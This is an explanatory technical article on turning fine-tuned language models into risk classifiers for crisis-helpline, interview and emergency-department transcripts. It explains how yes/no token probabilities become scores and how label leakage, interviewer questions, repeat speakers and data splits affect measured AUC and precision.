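# Fine-tuned language models as risk classifiers on conversation transcripts: AUC, calibration and token probabilities

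## How a language model is turned into a yes/no risk classifier

A language model reads a piece of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Developers train these models on large collections of text, mostly to write, but the same probabilities can be used to classify documents. A developer gives the model a document and a yes-or-no question about it, then uses the probability of the word "yes" as a score. When the document is a transcript (a written record of a conversation) and the question is about some danger, such as whether a caller is at high risk of suicide, the result is a risk classifier. Developers often fine-tune the model first, which means they continue its training on transcripts with known answers. They usually judge the classifier by its AUC, which measures how well the scores rank yes cases above no cases, and sometimes by its calibration, which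 measures how closely the scores match the observed frequency of yes cases.

Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, built such a classifier for Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline, whose callers speak Levantine Arabic. The recordings are too sensitive to leave the service, so the team ran speech recognition on the helpline's premises, where a second program removed the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers received only this redacted text. They also translated it into English with a large language model to test the same calls in both languages.

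Ma and colleagues took their labels, the yes/no answers that training and testing treat as the truth about each transcript, from records made by the helpline's operators. During a call, operators fill in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard questionnaire whose items on suicidal thoughts range from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with the intent to carry it out. A call is labeled "high risk" if the operator recorded any of the three most severe items, which involve a method, some intent to act, or a plan. A separate "at-risk" label covers the two less severe items. Both labels rely on the operator's record of the conversation, since nobody observed what the callers did later.

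Of 987 redacted transcripts, 545 matched a record in the service's database, and 438 of those had consistent records with at least one item filled in. After the team dropped calls with an undecidable label or an incomplete translation, 383 remained for at least one of the two tasks. The high-risk task had 297 calls, of which 30% were labeled yes, or positive. This share is called the prevalence, or base rate. The team used 237 calls for training and kept 60 for testing, 18 of them positive.

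### From a transcript to a score

The model's input, called the prompt, consists of an instruction containing the yes-or-no question and then the whole transcript, which has a median length of 934 words in the English version. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes all of them and produces a long list of numbers at the last position, the point where the answer should begin. A final matrix, the language-modelling head, converts that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one makes its token more likely. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

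$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but an invented vocabulary of four is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 5 | 148.4 | 0.644 |
| yes | 4 | 54.6 | 0.237 |
| The | 3 | 20.1 | 0.087 |
| I | 2 | 7.4 | 0.032 |

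Some of the probability falls on tokens that answer nothing. The usual remedy is to ignore them and rescale the two that matter:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \frac{0.237}{0.237 + 0.644} = 0.269$$

The sum in the softmax cancels out of this fraction, so the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It equals $1/(1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})})$, which is always 0.269 when the "yes" logit is 1 lower than the "no" logit. If the logit of "The" were 8 instead of 3, the model would almost certainly begin a sentence instead of answering. The probability of "yes" would fall to about 0.02 and that of "no" to about 0.05, but the score would still be 0.269.

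Ma and colleagues computed their ranking measures from this score. The same formula has also been used outside suicide prevention. In *Generative LLM Powered Conversational AI Application for Personalized Risk Assessment*, Roshani, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied it to questionnaire answers from 393 patients to predict severe COVID-19, and used the result directly as a risk score. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to messages that people send to AI systems and to the systems' replies, with the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "no" and "yes".

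A model's vocabulary often contains several versions of an answer word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. When Liu, Ding and colleagues had models classify patients as HIGH or LOW risk for diabetes in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), they therefore added up the probabilities of all single-token variants of each word before dividing. Models can also give one answer token a higher probability regardless of its meaning, so the experiments in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) use the letters A and B as answers and randomly choose which letter means "true" for each item.

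### Training on the answer token

Fine-tuning changes the model so that it gives the right answer more probability. Ma and colleagues turned each training call into an instruction, a transcript and a one-word target, and trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the call in the invented example is labelled yes, the loss is −ln 0.237, or 1.44. If it is labelled no, the loss is only −ln 0.644, or 0.44, because the model already gave "no" more probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. For a yes call, this raises the logit of "yes" and lowers every other logit, with larger reductions for tokens that had more probability.

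Ordinary language-model training applies this loss to every token of a text. Ma and colleagues masked the prompt, so only the answer token counted toward the loss. Without the mask, the loss would mostly have measured how well the model predicts the next word of a crisis call, because there would be hundreds of such predictions for every answer.

The loss also splits into two parts, because the probability of "yes" is the combined probability of "yes" and "no" multiplied by the score. In the example, the loss of 1.44 is the sum of −ln 0.881 = 0.13 and −ln 0.269 = 1.31. The first part falls as the model learns to answer in the required format, and the second trains the score. *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the first part by applying cross-entropy only to the logits of the permitted answers. Once a fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on "yes" and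 "no", the two losses are practically the same.

A model with 70 billion weights is expensive to retrain in full, and most groups now use low-rank adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. It leaves each large weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% of the original. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. Ma and colleagues used rank 16 in the attention and feed-forward parts of each model, and stored the fixed weights at reduced precision (four bits each) to save memory, a variant called QLoRA.

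The helpline study trained on 16 calls at a time, so one pass through its 237 training calls took about 15 updates, and its longer schedule of ten passes took about 150. So little training can work because the original model can already do most of the task. Chen and colleagues measured this on a mixture of general decision tasks. Without tuning, a model with 27 billion weights reached 97% of its tuned accuracy, and one with 0.8 billion reached 76%. Tuning on a sixteenth of their training data recovered most of the gain, but that was still 2,700 examples, more than ten times the number of helpline calls. The adapters are small compared with the model, but Chen and colleagues count about 40 million trainable numbers at rank 16 in a 9-billion-weight model, which is easily enough to memorise 237 transcripts.

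This is why developers set some transcripts aside. The algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. Developers use a validation set to choose settings, such as the rank of the adapters or the number of training passes, and a test set only to measure the finished classifier. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) followed this scheme in *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, where they trained models to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They trained on 116 speakers, compared ranks, batch sizes and training lengths on another 50, and tested on 71 more. Ma and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. They avoided a search over settings by giving every model the same recipe, but they did compare five language models, six older text classifiers and two training lengths, and they could only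 have made those comparisons on the 60 test calls.

### From a score to a decision

To turn a score into a decision, the classifier flags any transcript that scores above a threshold. The invented call above (0.269) is flagged at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. Roshani and colleagues explicitly set the threshold at 0.5. Ding and colleagues used a validation set to pick a separate threshold for each of three enforcement policies, from strict to loose. Ma and colleagues set no threshold. They had the model produce its most probable token and took that as the answer, counting any answer they could not parse as a no. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 as long as "yes" or "no" is the most probable token.

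Their best English-language model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned on the translated calls. On the 60 test calls of the high-risk task it produced these decisions:

| | Label: high risk | Label: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 16 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 22 |
| Model answers no | 2 (false negatives) | 36 (true negatives) | 38 |
| Total | 18 | 42 | 60 |

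Sensitivity is the share of positive transcripts that the classifier flags, 16 of 18, or 88.9%. Specificity is the share of negative transcripts that it does not flag, 36 of 42, or 85.7%. A supervisor who receives the flagged calls will care more about the positive predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly positive, 16 of 22, or 72.7%. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence because it is calculated from both columns of the table, while sensitivity and specificity each use only one. The 72.7% figure applies to a group in which 30% of calls are positive.

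With only 18 high-risk calls, one more miss would lower the sensitivity by more than five points, and Ma and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 67.2% to 96.9%. Their best model on the original Arabic, AceGPT with 70 billion weights, found 12 of the 18 and raised 3 false alarms. It seems less likely to flag a call than the English model, but the intervals overlap too much to tell whether the two differ.

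### Prompting alone, or a separate classification layer

One common alternative to fine-tuning on the answer token is zero-shot prompting, in which the developer gives the original model the same question and transcript without any training. In the helpline study, the results depended heavily on the model. The untuned English-language Llama found 11 of the 18 high-risk calls with 6 false alarms, and fine-tuning found five more without adding false alarms. The untuned AceGPT flagged no calls. Some of its answers may have been counted as "no" because they were in the wrong format, but its scores also ranked the calls poorly, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.91 after fine-tuning (random scores would give 0.5).

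An untuned model also has a threshold that nobody chose. Liu and colleagues gave four untuned models the records of 768 patients without saying how serious each kind of error was relative to the other. All four called too many people high risk. Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights flagged 98% of the patients who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion flagged 88% and 51%. AceGPT had the opposite problem on the helpline calls, where it flagged too few.

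Better prompts narrow the gap between untuned and fine-tuned models. Taherinezhad and colleagues put a few labelled transcripts into the prompt as examples and compared models by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. GPT-4o reached 0.81 with examples and 0.79 with fine-tuning, while Llama with 3 billion weights reached 0.73 with examples and 0.83 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does not always help when labels are very scarce. In the COVID-19 study, the AUC of the best untuned model fell from 0.75 to 0.65 after it was fine-tuned on 32 patients.

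The other alternative still trains the model, but the developer replaces the language-modelling head with a small classification layer that maps the final list of numbers directly to a score, without using words. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes about the smallest possible version, a single vector that adds 1,024 weights to a model with 0.6 billion. Taherinezhad and colleagues used a larger version, with three layers, and compared it with answer-token training on the same 71 test speakers.

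| Model | AUC, answer token | AUC, added layers | F1, answer token | F1, added layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 70B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The AUC hardly changes for four of the five models, and with 71 speakers, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little. The exception is MedAlpaca, which correctly flagged almost no impaired speakers after answer-token training. Taherinezhad and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how it splits text into tokens. A layer that doesn't output words avoids that problem.

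When few labels are available, one option is to train only the output layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried this on a 9-billion-weight model, training only the rows of the output layer that correspond to the answer letters. Accuracy on a set of human-labelled tasks rose by 0.1 points, compared with 5.6 points when they trained low-rank adapters throughout the model. They tested only one model and a linear output layer, so the result may not hold everywhere, but it suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model processes the text before the output layer.

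Each of these routes gives a developer one number per transcript. How far a reader can trust that number depends on whether the labels are right, whether the test data are new to the model, whether the score ranks calls well, and whether it can be read as a probability, so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of a high-risk label. In the helpline study, the labels rest on what operators entered under time pressure, and a single wrong entry is enough to make a call positive. The 60 test calls were not used in training, but they come from the same service as the other 237. Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 0.926 for the English model, from 18 positive and 42 negative calls. They used the score only to rank calls, and scores that rank calls well can still be far too high or far too low as probabilities.

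## What the label says and when it was made

Researchers who build transcript classifiers usually say they predict "risk", but they use the word for different kinds of label. Some labels record the content of a conversation, such as whether a caller mentioned a plan to die. Others record an expert's judgement of the person, such as a counsellor's rating. A smaller number record a later event, such as a suicide attempt in the following year.

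An AUC of 0.90 means that a random positive transcript has a 90% chance of scoring higher than a random negative one. How good that is depends on the label. If the label records whether the caller mentioned a plan, 0.90 is mediocre, because the answer is in the text and a careful reader would get nearly every call right. If the label is a counsellor's rating, 0.90 may be close to the best possible, since a second counsellor would disagree with the first about some calls. If the label is a suicide attempt in the following year, 0.90 would be very surprising, because much of what leads to an attempt happens after the call.

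The helpline's labels mix content and judgement, because operators decided for themselves whether a caller's answer counted. The AUC of 0.926 measures how well the model reproduces the operators' entries, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it also reproduces the operators' mistakes. The helpline is anonymous, so nobody can link its records to national identifiers and check either the operators' ratings or the model's against what happened to callers. Ma and colleagues cite a 2015 review by the Swedish Council on Health Technology Assessment, which found no suicide-risk questionnaire accurate enough to use on its own.

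### When the transcript contains the assessment

If the helpline's operators ask the Columbia scale's questions aloud, the transcript contains questions like "have you thought about how you would do it?" and the answers that the operators enter in the database. The model's task may then be closer to extracting those answers from the transcript than to prediction.

The study's rule for missing entries makes this more likely. Ma and colleagues counted a call as a negative example of high risk only if the operator had marked all three severe items absent, which left roughly 208 negative calls. If one item was blank and the others absent, they dropped the call. Operators can infer some of these answers from the rest of the conversation, but many probably follow a question and a spoken reply.

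The lower AUCs for the milder "at-risk" label also fit this reading. The best English model had an AUC of 0.926 for high risk and 0.872 for at-risk, and the Arabic model that was best for high risk had 0.906 and 0.822. Ma and colleagues think that callers talk about methods and plans directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. Another possible explanation is that the severe items show up more clearly in the questions and answers. The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

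Two tests could show whether the model depended on the assessment. The first is to delete the operator's turns, then train and test the model again. The second is to cut each transcript just before the first question from the scale. If the AUC falls sharply in either test, the model depended on the assessment. The second test also removes much ordinary conversation, so a fair comparison would remove an equally long stretch from elsewhere. Ma and colleagues do not describe separating the two speakers, so they would need to do that before running the first test.

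Deleting the operator's turns is the weaker test because the caller's answers stay in. Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, used recordings from a hotline in Hangzhou, China, that had the caller and the operator on separate channels, and gave their models only the caller's words. But the operators had used a depression and suicide questionnaire to guide the conversation, and after the call they filled in the log that supplied the labels. A caller who says "yes, next week, when my parents are away" is still answering a question about a plan, even if the question has been removed from the text.

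The best text model in that study identified high-risk calls with an F1 of 80.5%. Adding the sound of the caller's voice gave no significant improvement, and a model that learned how to weight the two sources put nearly all the weight on the text. Rao and colleagues conclude that the signs of high risk lie mostly in what callers disclose. The definition of the label would also produce this result, because operators learn about the criteria mainly by asking. A call was high risk if the caller had suicidal thoughts and a specific plan, or suicidal thoughts and at least five points for other risk factors.

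### What an interviewer's questions give away

Researchers who study depression found a subtler version of the problem in DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews in English. Each participant talks with Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room who picks her lines from a list of 191. The label comes from the PHQ-8, a short depression questionnaire that participants fill in separately, so the interview doesn't contain the questions that define the label.

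Several groups had reported better results after adding Ellie's lines to the participants' answers, and they attributed the gain to useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, checked this by training the same models once on the participants' words alone and once on Ellie's alone. A Longformer, a language model built for long documents, reached an F1 (averaged over depressed and non-depressed participants) of 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's. A graph-based model that ignores word order reached 0.85 from the participants' words and 0.88 from Ellie's.

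Ellie's lines contain information about the label because she responds to what participants tell her. When a participant says that a doctor has diagnosed them with depression, she asks how long ago, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. A model can learn to associate these follow-up questions with depression without using the answers that prompted them. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the graph-based model relied on only four of Ellie's questions. It did not use her direct question about a diagnosis, presumably because she also asks it of people who aren't depressed.

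Burdisso and colleagues also split the interviews in half. The Longformer scored 0.84 on Ellie's lines from the second half, the same as on her lines from the full interview, and 0.60 on those from the first half. Most of her questions about past mental health problems come after the midpoint. The evaluation set had only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants, so a gap of 0.12 in F1 depends on the results for a handful of people. The split-half test and the analysis of individual questions are better evidence than the headline comparison.

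The follow-up study was less tidy. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ, on an extended version with a fully automatic interviewer (E-DAIC), and on ANDROIDS, a set of 116 Italian interviews with diagnoses by clinicians. These are the F1 scores for the Longformer:

| Interviews | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
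|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, test set | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Watawana and colleagues conclude that the bias holds across datasets and types of model. The Italian result is hard to explain without such a bias, especially as the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. An interviewer who knew or guessed which participants were patients might phrase the same question differently, and that alone could explain the result. The other rows are weaker evidence. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, the interviewer-only Longformer reached 0.73, while a very similar model had reached 0.84 two years earlier on the same 35 interviews. On the test set it did worse than the participant-only model, and the interviewer-only graph model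 fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The interviewer's words help predict the label, but how much depends on the corpus and the model.

This may not always be an error. Interviewers ask follow-up questions because they have noticed something, and a model that picks up on those questions is using real information. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for. Ma and colleagues suggest that theirs could flag calls for a supervisor, help to prioritise callers for follow-up, or remind an operator to complete the risk assessment. A supervisor looking for calls in which someone mentioned a plan won't mind that the operator's questions prompted it. But relying on those questions is a problem for the reminder, which has to work on calls in which nobody has asked them.

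*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a monitoring study of a US telephone network that found no suicide-risk assessment in over half of the calls. The Lebanese study has no labels for calls without an assessment, since it kept only calls with at least one item on file. A model that learned to look for the questions would probably do worst on the calls where a reminder to ask them would help most.

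### A label made a month after the recording

The cleanest way to rule out this kind of leakage is to make the recording first and the label later. Victoria Mueller and colleagues did this for PREVIA, an ensemble of language models they published in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Predicting PTSD in the ED Using Patient Narratives* (2026), they recorded 145 patients at two New York trauma centres within 24 hours of an injury, as the patients described what had brought them to the emergency department. A month later, clinicians assessed each patient for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with a standard structured interview, the CAPS-5. Doctors can't diagnose PTSD until symptoms have lasted a month, so the recording could not contain the diagnosis. The label is still an expert's judgement, but of the patient's condition a month after the recording.

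PREVIA flagged 41 of the 43 patients who developed PTSD, with a precision of 50%. Psychiatric News also reports an overall accuracy of 78.5%, but if these figures all come from the same set of flags, PREVIA classified about 70% of patients correctly. A precision of 50% means about 41 false positives, which leaves about 61 of the other 102 patients correctly cleared, and (41 + 61) / 145 is 70%. The 78.5% may be balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. With 39 false positives, precision is 51%, sensitivity is 95.3% and specificity is 61.8%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 78.6%. The 78.5% could also be an AUC, since the article describes it as accuracy in "discriminating" PTSD from no PTSD.

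Positive cases make up 30% of this group, the same share as in the helpline's high-risk task, where the best model's precision was 72.7%. The two thresholds differ, so part of the gap in precision may come from PREVIA flagging more than half of all patients. But predicting a condition that hasn't developed yet should be harder than recovering an assessment made during the call, and the figures are consistent with that.

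The CAPS-5 also produces a score, and the diagnosis depends on the cutoff. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to include people with some symptoms but not the full disorder, the number of positive patients rose from 43 to 58, and PREVIA found 52 of them. If PREVIA flagged the same patients both times, the lower cutoff alone turned 11 false alarms into correct detections.

Stories told after an accident may be a limited guide to symptoms. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives* studied 400 participants aged 7 to 17 who had gone to emergency departments in the UK or South Africa and described the event one month afterwards. Two language models fine-tuned on these accounts predicted symptom severity worse than always guessing the average. When the researchers added the children's own reports about their memories of the event, a linear model explained 57% of the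 variation in severity. Direct questions seem to have drawn out information that the stories lacked. This doesn't contradict PREVIA, since children and adults may differ and the models were older and smaller than those available now, but PREVIA's result needs repeating on new patients.

### Timing within a conversation

Most classifiers assign one label to a whole conversation, but a live tool has to score an unfinished one. Broadbent and colleagues examined classification partway through text chats from SafeUT, a crisis service in the western United States. They trained a model on most of 5,992 chats, with the risk level the counsellor assigned to each as the label. About 15% were "higher risk", which ranged from moderate risk to an emergency referral. The model's AUC was 0.90, and it identified 62% of the higher-risk chats.

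The researchers then picked one chat at random from each of three groups (those the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly and missed) and plotted the model's risk probability as the messages accumulated. In the first, the probability jumped when the client wrote "I want to kill myself". It also rose when a distressed client suddenly stopped replying. In the missed chat, it was high while the client was in distress and fell as the conversation became casual.

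That last curve shows an ambiguity in the label. The service tells its counsellors to rate the whole encounter, so a client who was suicidal at the start and calm at the end can still receive a high rating, while the model's final score reflects the calm ending. Reviewers reread 32 chats that the model had missed and found that the client's problem had been resolved by the end in 20 of them. Some of these misses may therefore be disagreements about which moment the label describes.

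Three curves are only an illustration, and they can't show whether the model gives advance warning, because a counsellor reads "I want to kill myself" at the same moment that the score jumps. To test for advance warning, researchers would have to compute the AUC after the first ten messages, the first twenty and so on, and compare when the score crosses a threshold with when the counsellor recognises the danger. Burdisso and colleagues' split of the interviews is a crude version of this test. An AUC of 0.60 or 0.90 on whole transcripts doesn't show how a tool would perform halfway through a call.

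### When the raters disagree

Broadbent and colleagues also used those rereadings to check whether the model or the counsellor was right. The reviewers agreed with the model on 15 of the 32 chats that it had scored as lower risk and the counsellor as higher. The article is inconsistent about the 33 chats with the opposite disagreement. According to its table, the reviewers rated 13 of them as higher risk, but according to its text they rated only 40% as lower risk, which would leave about 20 as higher. The reviewers therefore agreed with the model on at least 28 of these 65 supposed errors.

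Broadbent and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned real indicators of risk despite unreliable labels, but the design of the check favours that conclusion. The reviewers reread only the chats on which the model and counsellor disagreed, so their review could raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it. A sample of the agreed cases might have included some where both were wrong. Some of the overturned counsellor ratings may also have been right, because counsellors could see a client's earlier use of the service and the reviewers may not have had that information.

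Experts who read the same text also disagree. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four trained counsellors rated 100 conversations from a German crisis chat service on a 16-item suicide-risk scale. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.91 for deciding whether a client was at low risk, but 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high risk. The counsellors agreed perfectly on whether clients heard voices (1.00) and much less on hopelessness (0.62).

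Thomas and colleagues combined the four experts' ratings by majority vote and counted a two-to-two split as "absent", which pushes labels towards lower risk. Hopelessness, for example, carries three points on this scale, and high risk runs from 9 to 11 points. A tied vote on that item can move a client from 11 points to 8, which is moderate risk.

Under the helpline's rule, by contrast, any one of three items makes a call high risk. If an operator wrongly marks each item present 3% of the time, the chance of at least one false mark on a call that should be negative is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. An operator who overlooks a caller's only severe item will also turn a positive call into a negative one, so Ma and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of the rule when they write that it makes label errors push in one direction only. Such a miss is less likely when a caller has all three items. If the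 operator misses each of them 10% of the time, the chance of missing all three is one in a thousand.

Errors like these limit the AUC that even a perfect model can achieve. If the errors are unrelated to the model's score among calls of the same true class, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p_1 - p_0)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of calls with a positive label that are truly positive, and $p_0$ is the share of calls with a negative label that are truly positive. Take 1,000 calls, of which 250 are truly high risk. With the 3% error rate, about 65 of the other 750 also receive a positive label, so $p_1$ is 250/315, or 0.79. If operators miss nobody, $p_0$ is zero, and a model that ranks every call perfectly gets a measured AUC of about 0.90.

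A fine-tuned model can exceed that ceiling if the label errors follow a pattern. For example, if operators tend to mark a plan as present whenever a caller mentions medication, the model can learn to do the same from the training calls. Its measured AUC then rises because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

The helpline data contain one hint of how often the labels are wrong. The service database had more than one record for 171 of the calls, and for 17 of those (10%) the records conflicted about the caller's suicidal thoughts. Ma and colleagues dropped those 17 calls. The other 374 matched calls had only one record each, so their labels could not be checked this way.

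## Which transcripts count as held out

Held-out transcripts are those not used to train the model or choose its settings. A held-out transcript can still share its caller, operator, clinic or month with many training transcripts, and each overlap gives the model a way to do well on the test that it may not have once deployed. For example, copying an operator's labelling habits improves a model's test score only if the same operator labelled some of the test calls, which depends on how the researchers divide the data.

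A held-out transcript must at least be absent from the training set, since a call that appeared in both sets would test only the model's memory. Overlap can occur when researchers cut long interviews into pieces and divide the pieces between the sets at random, or when they have the same call in two languages. Ma and colleagues kept the Arabic and English versions of each call in the same set.

A new transcript from a person already in the training data is a subtler problem. Someone who calls in March and again in May will probably mention the same divorce and the same job, and deleting names doesn't remove those details. If both calls have the same label, the model can learn to predict that label from the details. Interviewers can cause a similar problem. If one operator opens every call with the same phrase and marks "intent" more readily than colleagues do, the model can learn to associate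 that phrase with a positive label.

The proportion of positive cases differs between sites. Suppose a study pools equal numbers of transcripts from two clinics, and 60% are positive at one and 10% at the other. A model that only recognises the clinic from the interviewer's opening lines, and scores everyone from the first clinic higher, reaches an AUC of 0.77 without using anything the patients said. Recognising the clinic would not help it tell patients apart at a third clinic.

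A service's scripts, transcription software and mix of callers change over time. If the test calls come from the same months as the training calls, the test doesn't measure how well the model performs after such changes, yet every call it handles in use will come from after the training period.

### Callers nobody can identify

Ma and colleagues split the helpline calls four to one at random, stratified so that both sets have the same share of positive calls. No call is in both sets, but they cannot rule out that some callers are, because the helpline is anonymous and the team removed phone numbers from the file names before release.

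The number of repeat callers is unknown, but suppose that one call in ten came from someone who appears twice in the data. About 6 of the 60 test calls would then come from such callers, and for about 5 of those, the same person's other call would be in the training set. This overlap wouldn't make a useless classifier look good, but the test set has only 18 positive calls, so two or three from people who are also in the training set could noticeably change the results. The overlap could also lower measured performance if a caller was at high risk one month and calmer the next.

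The helpline could prevent most of this overlap without giving up anonymity. Its staff could replace each phone number with a random code, and the researchers could then keep all calls with the same code on one side of the split. Some overlap would remain, because families share phones and people change numbers. Adding a code for each operator would be easier, since the service knows who took each call. The published split ignores operators, so the same people presumably answered calls in both sets.

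### 373 people, 678 transcripts

Research interviews usually come with a participant number, so researchers can avoid the overlap. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used 678 transcripts from 373 people, most of whom had mild psychotic symptoms that can precede a first episode. Participants had interviews at the start and at up to seven follow-ups over two years. Each transcript covers the first 30 minutes of an interview. The team cut the transcripts into segments on 15 symptoms, such as suspiciousness or hearing things, and got 4,691 scored segments from 556 visits.

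Zhu and colleagues only prompted their 11 models, partly because they had too few transcripts for fine-tuning, so there was no training set from which participants could leak into the test set. Anyone who fine-tunes on these interviews will have to split by person. With a random 80:20 split by transcript, a participant with two transcripts has a 32% chance of appearing in both sets, and one with eight has an 83% chance. The study also included healthy controls, who would probably keep a negative label at every visit, so a model could label their test transcripts correctly just by recognising them from training.

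An experiment from another field shows how much this can matter. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) tested forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. One comparison model, a simple text classifier based on word counts, had an AUC of 0.667 when Fezzi divided the 675 trials at random, and 0.597 when he kept all trials from the same drug programme on the same side of the split. About 40% of the classifier's apparent skill above chance therefore came from having trials of the same programme in both the training and test sets. Training only on trials that started earlier gave an AUC of 0.580.

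The same logic applies to confidence intervals, even for a model that nobody fine-tuned. The bootstrap, a common way to compute them, draws a new sample of the same size from the test data with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. This works if the items drawn are independent, but segments from one person are not. A model that mistakes someone's sarcasm for paranoia at one visit will probably do so at the next.

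The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a sensitivity of 93.4% (326 of 349 positive visits). About 171 of the 373 participants (45.8%) met the criteria in the parts of the interview that the transcripts cover. If both figures use the same criteria, the positive visits came from only about 171 people, with about two visits each. To account for these repeated visits, the bootstrap should draw 373 people and include all the segments of each person drawn.

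A standard formula gives the size of the error. If each person contributes $m$ items and the correlation between two items from the same person is $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

There are 12.6 segments per person here. Even if the correlation between a person's segments is only 0.1, the variance is 2.2 times what it would be if segments were independent, so a correct interval would be about 1.5 times as wide. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples to compare error rates between groups of segments, but do not say whether they sampled people or segments. The model's sensitivity was 0.38 lower at the Hartford site than at Melbourne, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.66 lower. If they sampled segments, an interval 1.5 times as wide would include zero. The proper correction is probably smaller, because sensitivity counts only positive segments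 and each person has fewer of those.

Sensitivity differed from Melbourne's by more than 0.10 at 58% of the sites. The models had not trained on any site's interviews, so they can't have learned site-specific patterns from the study. Zhu and colleagues suggest differences in recruitment and interviewing style as possible causes, and some sites had few participants. A fine-tuned model would face the same problems and could also use the site as a shortcut to the label.

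### What each way of testing estimates

A single random split takes the least compute. It estimates how well one trained model does on new transcripts from the same pool, but the estimate depends on which transcripts land in the test set. Researchers can instead repeat the random split, say twenty times, and retrain each time. The average then estimates how well the training procedure performs, and the spread shows how much a single result depends on chance. The spread is not a proper confidence interval, because the twenty test sets overlap.

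In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the transcripts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has been the test set once. On the helpline's high-risk task, this would give test scores for all 297 calls, about 89 of them positive, instead of 60 calls with 18 positive. The drawback for fine-tuned language models is computing time. Ma and colleagues trained five models on two languages and two tasks, which is 20 training runs for each training length, and five folds would make it 100. The test scores would also come from five versions of each model, each trained on 80% of the calls. The version a helpline would install, trained on all 297 calls, would not have been tested.

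Cross-validation tends to overstate performance when researchers also use it to choose the settings. If they try ten recipes and report the best cross-validated score, that score is partly luck on these calls. Using the test set to decide when to stop training has the same effect. Nested cross-validation avoids this. For each of the five test parts, researchers compare the recipes by a second cross-validation on the other four parts, retrain the winner on all four, and then score it on the test part. The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of recipe. For the helpline's five models and two training lengths, this takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 training runs for one task in one language. Comparing fewer recipes would reduce that number.

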